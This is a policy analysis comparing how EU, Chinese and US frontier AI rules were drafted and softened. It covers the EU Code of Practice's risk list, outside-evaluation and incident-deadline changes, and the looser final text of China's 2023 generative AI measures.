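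If Congress asked for frontier AI rules that were 10% stricter, officials could lower the computation threshold by 10%, lower the benchmark score that brings a model under the rule, or add three days to the window. Nobody could calculate which change would prevent the most harm, or whether any of them would prevent a tenth of the harm. The two sides of a dispute over strictness therefore couldn't compromise simply by choosing a figure between their positions, as Barr tried to do when he cut 19% to 9%.

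The lack of a unit for measuring risk matters less for some AI rules than for others. CISA's rule specifies which events companies must report and how quickly, without measuring risk, and a reporting rule for AI developers could do the same. Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release is harder because it requires some judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

AI also has no regulator with a statute of its own. EPA, the bank regulators and CISA all have laws that direct their work, and EPA's law required it to continue that work. CAISI tests models only if developers agree, and the officials who designed the 2026 framework worked under a presidential order. If those officials let the work lapse, nobody could sue to make them resume it, the way environmental groups sued EPA over ozone. They also can't tell a reluctant president that the law requires the work.

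A statute for frontier AI would fix that problem, but it wouldn't guarantee a quick rule, and a delay would also leave the tests outdated. EPA could still use its 2011 ozone limit in 2015 because ozone hadn't changed, but a test written for the models of 2022 would be of little use in 2026. Congress could deal with this by putting the duty to test models in law and letting an agency update the tests, much as the Clean Air Act sets the goal of protecting health and lets EPA change the limit.

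## How the European Union and China drafted their AI rules

The European Commission and China's internet regulator published drafts of their AI rules, so anyone can check which duties they softened. The White House did not do this for Executive Order 14409. The European text is a voluntary code on how to comply with a binding law, while the Chinese text is itself a binding regulation.

### The law behind the EU Code

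Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

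The Act states these duties in a few general sentences. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that a code of practice was meant to turn them into working rules. A developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses to sign must still meet the duties and prove its compliance some other way.

### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, and these experts wrote the draft, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers.

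Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Model developers also had a separate workshop on 23 October, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records. The experts had nearly 430 written submissions to work from, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

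Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The March draft came about three weeks later than expected (Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final text was due on 2 May and came out on 10 July, 69 days late.

Missing the May deadline had little effect, because developers' duties didn't start until 2 August. If the Code hadn't been ready by then, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself, and companies would probably have had less say in those.

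### What changed between the drafts

The November draft listed six systemic risks for developers to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By March the list had shrunk to four. Automated AI research no longer had its own category, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

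The experts demoted risks to fundamental rights because, they said, other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the data protection regulation, dealt with them better. CDT, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws don't cover risks that come from the general-purpose model itself. It cited research which found that larger models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. This is a good argument for assessing discrimination in the model itself, since a business that builds a product on the model can't easily remove the prejudice.

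The model-sharing company Hugging Face also disliked the risk list, but wanted companies to be free to focus on more immediate dangers (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*).

The final text partly reversed the March change. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They can still conclude that there are none.

The March draft also dropped the key performance indicators, the specific measures officials could have used to check whether a company was keeping a commitment, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). This gave companies more freedom to choose their methods but made the AI Office's job harder. The draft still required each company to define tiers of risk, set its own limit on the risk it would accept, and plan how to suspend development if it couldn't reduce a risk enough (Digital Policy Alert's *European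 Commission published third draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*).

Companies fought hardest over outside evaluators. Some industry lobbyists wanted the Code to encourage outside evaluation rather than require it. They pointed out that the Act lets developers choose internal testing and that few outsiders are qualified. LexisNexis reports that the March draft narrowed the requirement and added a grace period until November 2025. The final Code still requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

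On incidents, the Act itself only tells developers to report "without undue delay". The final Code gives them deadlines for an initial report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

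The US task force has left the starting point open. The Code settles it in a few lines, but American officials would have to decide which incidents to cover before copying those lines.

### Who signed, and what refusing costs

By the time the duties began, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the initial signatories.

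The Code states that it adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Kaplan had a point, though, because a company that signs accepts a 15-day deadline where the Act only prohibits "undue delay". Still, the Act needed some interpretation, and a company that rejects the Code's interpretation has to defend its own. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that such companies may face closer scrutiny.

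For the first year, nobody could fine a developer for breaching these duties. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 for new models and start a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began (AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

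These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. The Commission must take a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but signing doesn't give the company immunity. A developer can still refuse the Code and use its own methods, but since August it has run the risk that officials will find them inadequate. A developer that refuses the American framework faces no such penalty under Executive Order 14409.

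### How China's internet regulator drafts a rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices what people can read and post online, has written most of the country's AI regulations. Xi Jinping sets their general direction, while officials, academics and companies argue over the details. Western commentators often assume that Xi dictates the regulations, but Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found little sign of that.

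The usual steps, as far as outsiders can reconstruct them, come from Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus prepares a draft. It may consult more than 100 experts and ask some of them to write parts of it.
2. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes it for comment, often under its own name alone.
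4. A revised text goes round the ministries again, and some of them sign the final version.

The CAC doesn't announce which bureau drafted a set of rules. Sheehan infers it from the office that receives public comments. For the generative AI rules, that was the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau.

### The April draft and the July text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, on 11 April 2023. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier. The final text is dated 10 July and carries the names of seven agencies. The table compares the draft in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) with the final text in the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

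| Subject | April draft | July text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model produces | "shall be true and accurate" | Take measures to "increase the accuracy and reliability" of content | Looser |
| Training data | Developers must "ensure" that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take measures to "increase" those qualities | Looser |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public doesn't get the service | Looser |
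| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities | No retraining deadline, but a new duty to report |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service | Looser |
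| Foreign services | No separate clause | Officials can have non-compliant ones blocked | Stricter |

The accuracy clauses changed the most. The April wording would have put every developer in breach, because none could guarantee that a chatbot's output would always be accurate. The July wording requires developers to make an effort, so a company that tried and failed may still have complied.

Losing the fines mattered less, because 100,000 yuan was only about $14,000. A large company would worry much more about having its service suspended, and that power remained. Other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity also carry penalties.

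Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, argue that inspections became stricter because companies must now hand over their training data and algorithms, not just descriptions of them. But the translated text of the measures requires companies to explain their data and algorithms and to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, which could mean full access or something less.

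### Why the CAC gave way

Companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime gave feedback on the draft, according to Sun and Zeng, and Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot, also lobbied quietly. The resulting rule was one of the most heavily amended in the CAC's history, according to MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*.

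Chinese officials had other reasons to listen. The economy was weak, ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead, and American export controls threatened China's supply of chips. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the measures mainly help the industry and offer the public little protection.

The economic ministries gained a formal role between the two texts. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, signed second, after the CAC. The order of signatures shows rank in Chinese government, and the Carnegie Endowment takes the NDRC's place as evidence of its growing influence over AI. The science and industry ministries signed too. The July text also added clauses encouraging innovation and the sharing of computing power and data, work that mostly belongs to those ministries.

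In practice the measures remained demanding. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and CAC teams checked how models answered politically sensitive questions. A 2024 technical standard replaced some vague requirements with numbers. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. That is a target engineers can work towards, unlike the April draft's requirement that output be true.

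### Later Chinese rules and frontier safety

That standard also tells developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test for these dangers. Most of the standard concerns content, as do the labelling rules for AI-generated material that took effect in September 2025.

The industry ministry led work on a draft about AI ethics that year. It wrote the text with ten other bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, according to Geopolitechs. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI companions. The University of Cologne says these measures treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Both the draft and the measures focus more on how people develop and use AI than on catastrophic misuse.

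China has handled the more extreme risks mostly through voluntary steps. Sixteen companies announced safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model, and a few weeks later leading Chinese experts launched an association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Scholars have also drafted national AI laws, one of which would require licenses for high-risk activities. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that these drafts have no legal effect.

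### What outsiders can learn from published drafts

| | EU Code | China's 2023 measures | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts officially published before the final text | Three | One | None |
| Time from first published draft to final text | 238 days | 90 days | Not applicable |
| Written comments on a draft | From members of the working groups and other registered participants | From anyone | None invited |
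| Official reasons for changes | Some, in the drafts | Few | Brief remarks by Trump |

Published drafts let researchers date a change and compare it with what companies and campaigners had asked for. CDT could respond to the experts' stated reason for demoting discrimination, and the final text moved partly toward its position. Critics of the American order had only a leaked text to react to.

The European experts published nothing between the March draft and the July text, so outsiders can't tell when they made each change in the 102 days after comments closed, or who persuaded them to make it. China's record has a similar gap. The CAC approved its revised measures on 23 May 2023, 13 days after comments closed, but didn't release them until July.

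Comparing a draft with the final regulation also misses any influence that came before the draft. In 2020, the Chinese technology company Tencent published a report that promoted the term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes". The CAC's 2022 draft on fake and synthetic media used Tencent's term. Sheehan points out that this may have backfired on Tencent, because the broader term also covered ordinary AI-generated text and images, so the rule applied to more products.

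### Whether economic agencies soften a text

China's 2023 measures don't clearly show that a rule gets softer when economic agencies join in. The CAC issued a strict draft alone, and the later version, which the NDRC and two other pro-development ministries joined in issuing, was much looser. But if the CAC followed its usual steps, the same ministries may well have seen the strict draft before the CAC published it. Public criticism came between the two versions and could explain the softening equally well. The CAC had also approved a revised text at its own meeting on 23 May. If that text already had the looser clauses, the ministries may have had little left to change.

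By contrast, China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms became stricter when the market regulator joined the CAC in signing them. The final text added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which Sheehan thinks the regulator probably asked for. The regulator is also an economic agency, but it enforces competition law and so had its own reasons to be tough on large companies.

In Europe, the same group of experts drafted the rules throughout and still dropped the performance indicators and narrowed outside evaluation, so a text can soften without a new agency's involvement. The claim that new agencies soften a text is more plausible if it is limited to agencies whose job is to promote growth. Even then, their influence can't be separated from that of the companies in the Chinese case.

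### Whether voluntary codes soften less

Companies might fight a voluntary code less hard than a binding rule because they can refuse to sign it, so drafters might soften it less. The EU and Chinese cases seem to fit this pattern. The EU Code kept outside evaluation, incident reports and four risks that signatories must assess, while China's drafters dropped the strictest accuracy requirements from their binding measures and exempted a whole class of uses.

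But the Chinese draft had more room to be weakened, because it started with a standard that nobody could meet. The EU Code is also a poor example of a voluntary rule. Companies lobbied hard on it because they expected officials to judge them by it whether or not they signed. The experts couldn't give up evaluation or incident reporting entirely, because the AI Act requires both. That binding law may therefore explain why the Code wasn't weakened more.

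There is also reason to expect the opposite, because the drafters of a voluntary code need companies to sign and may weaken it to win over a reluctant one. The experts softened several clauses, but Meta still did not sign. The White House Accord would be a better test of the claim because no statute backs it, but the White House published only the signed text.
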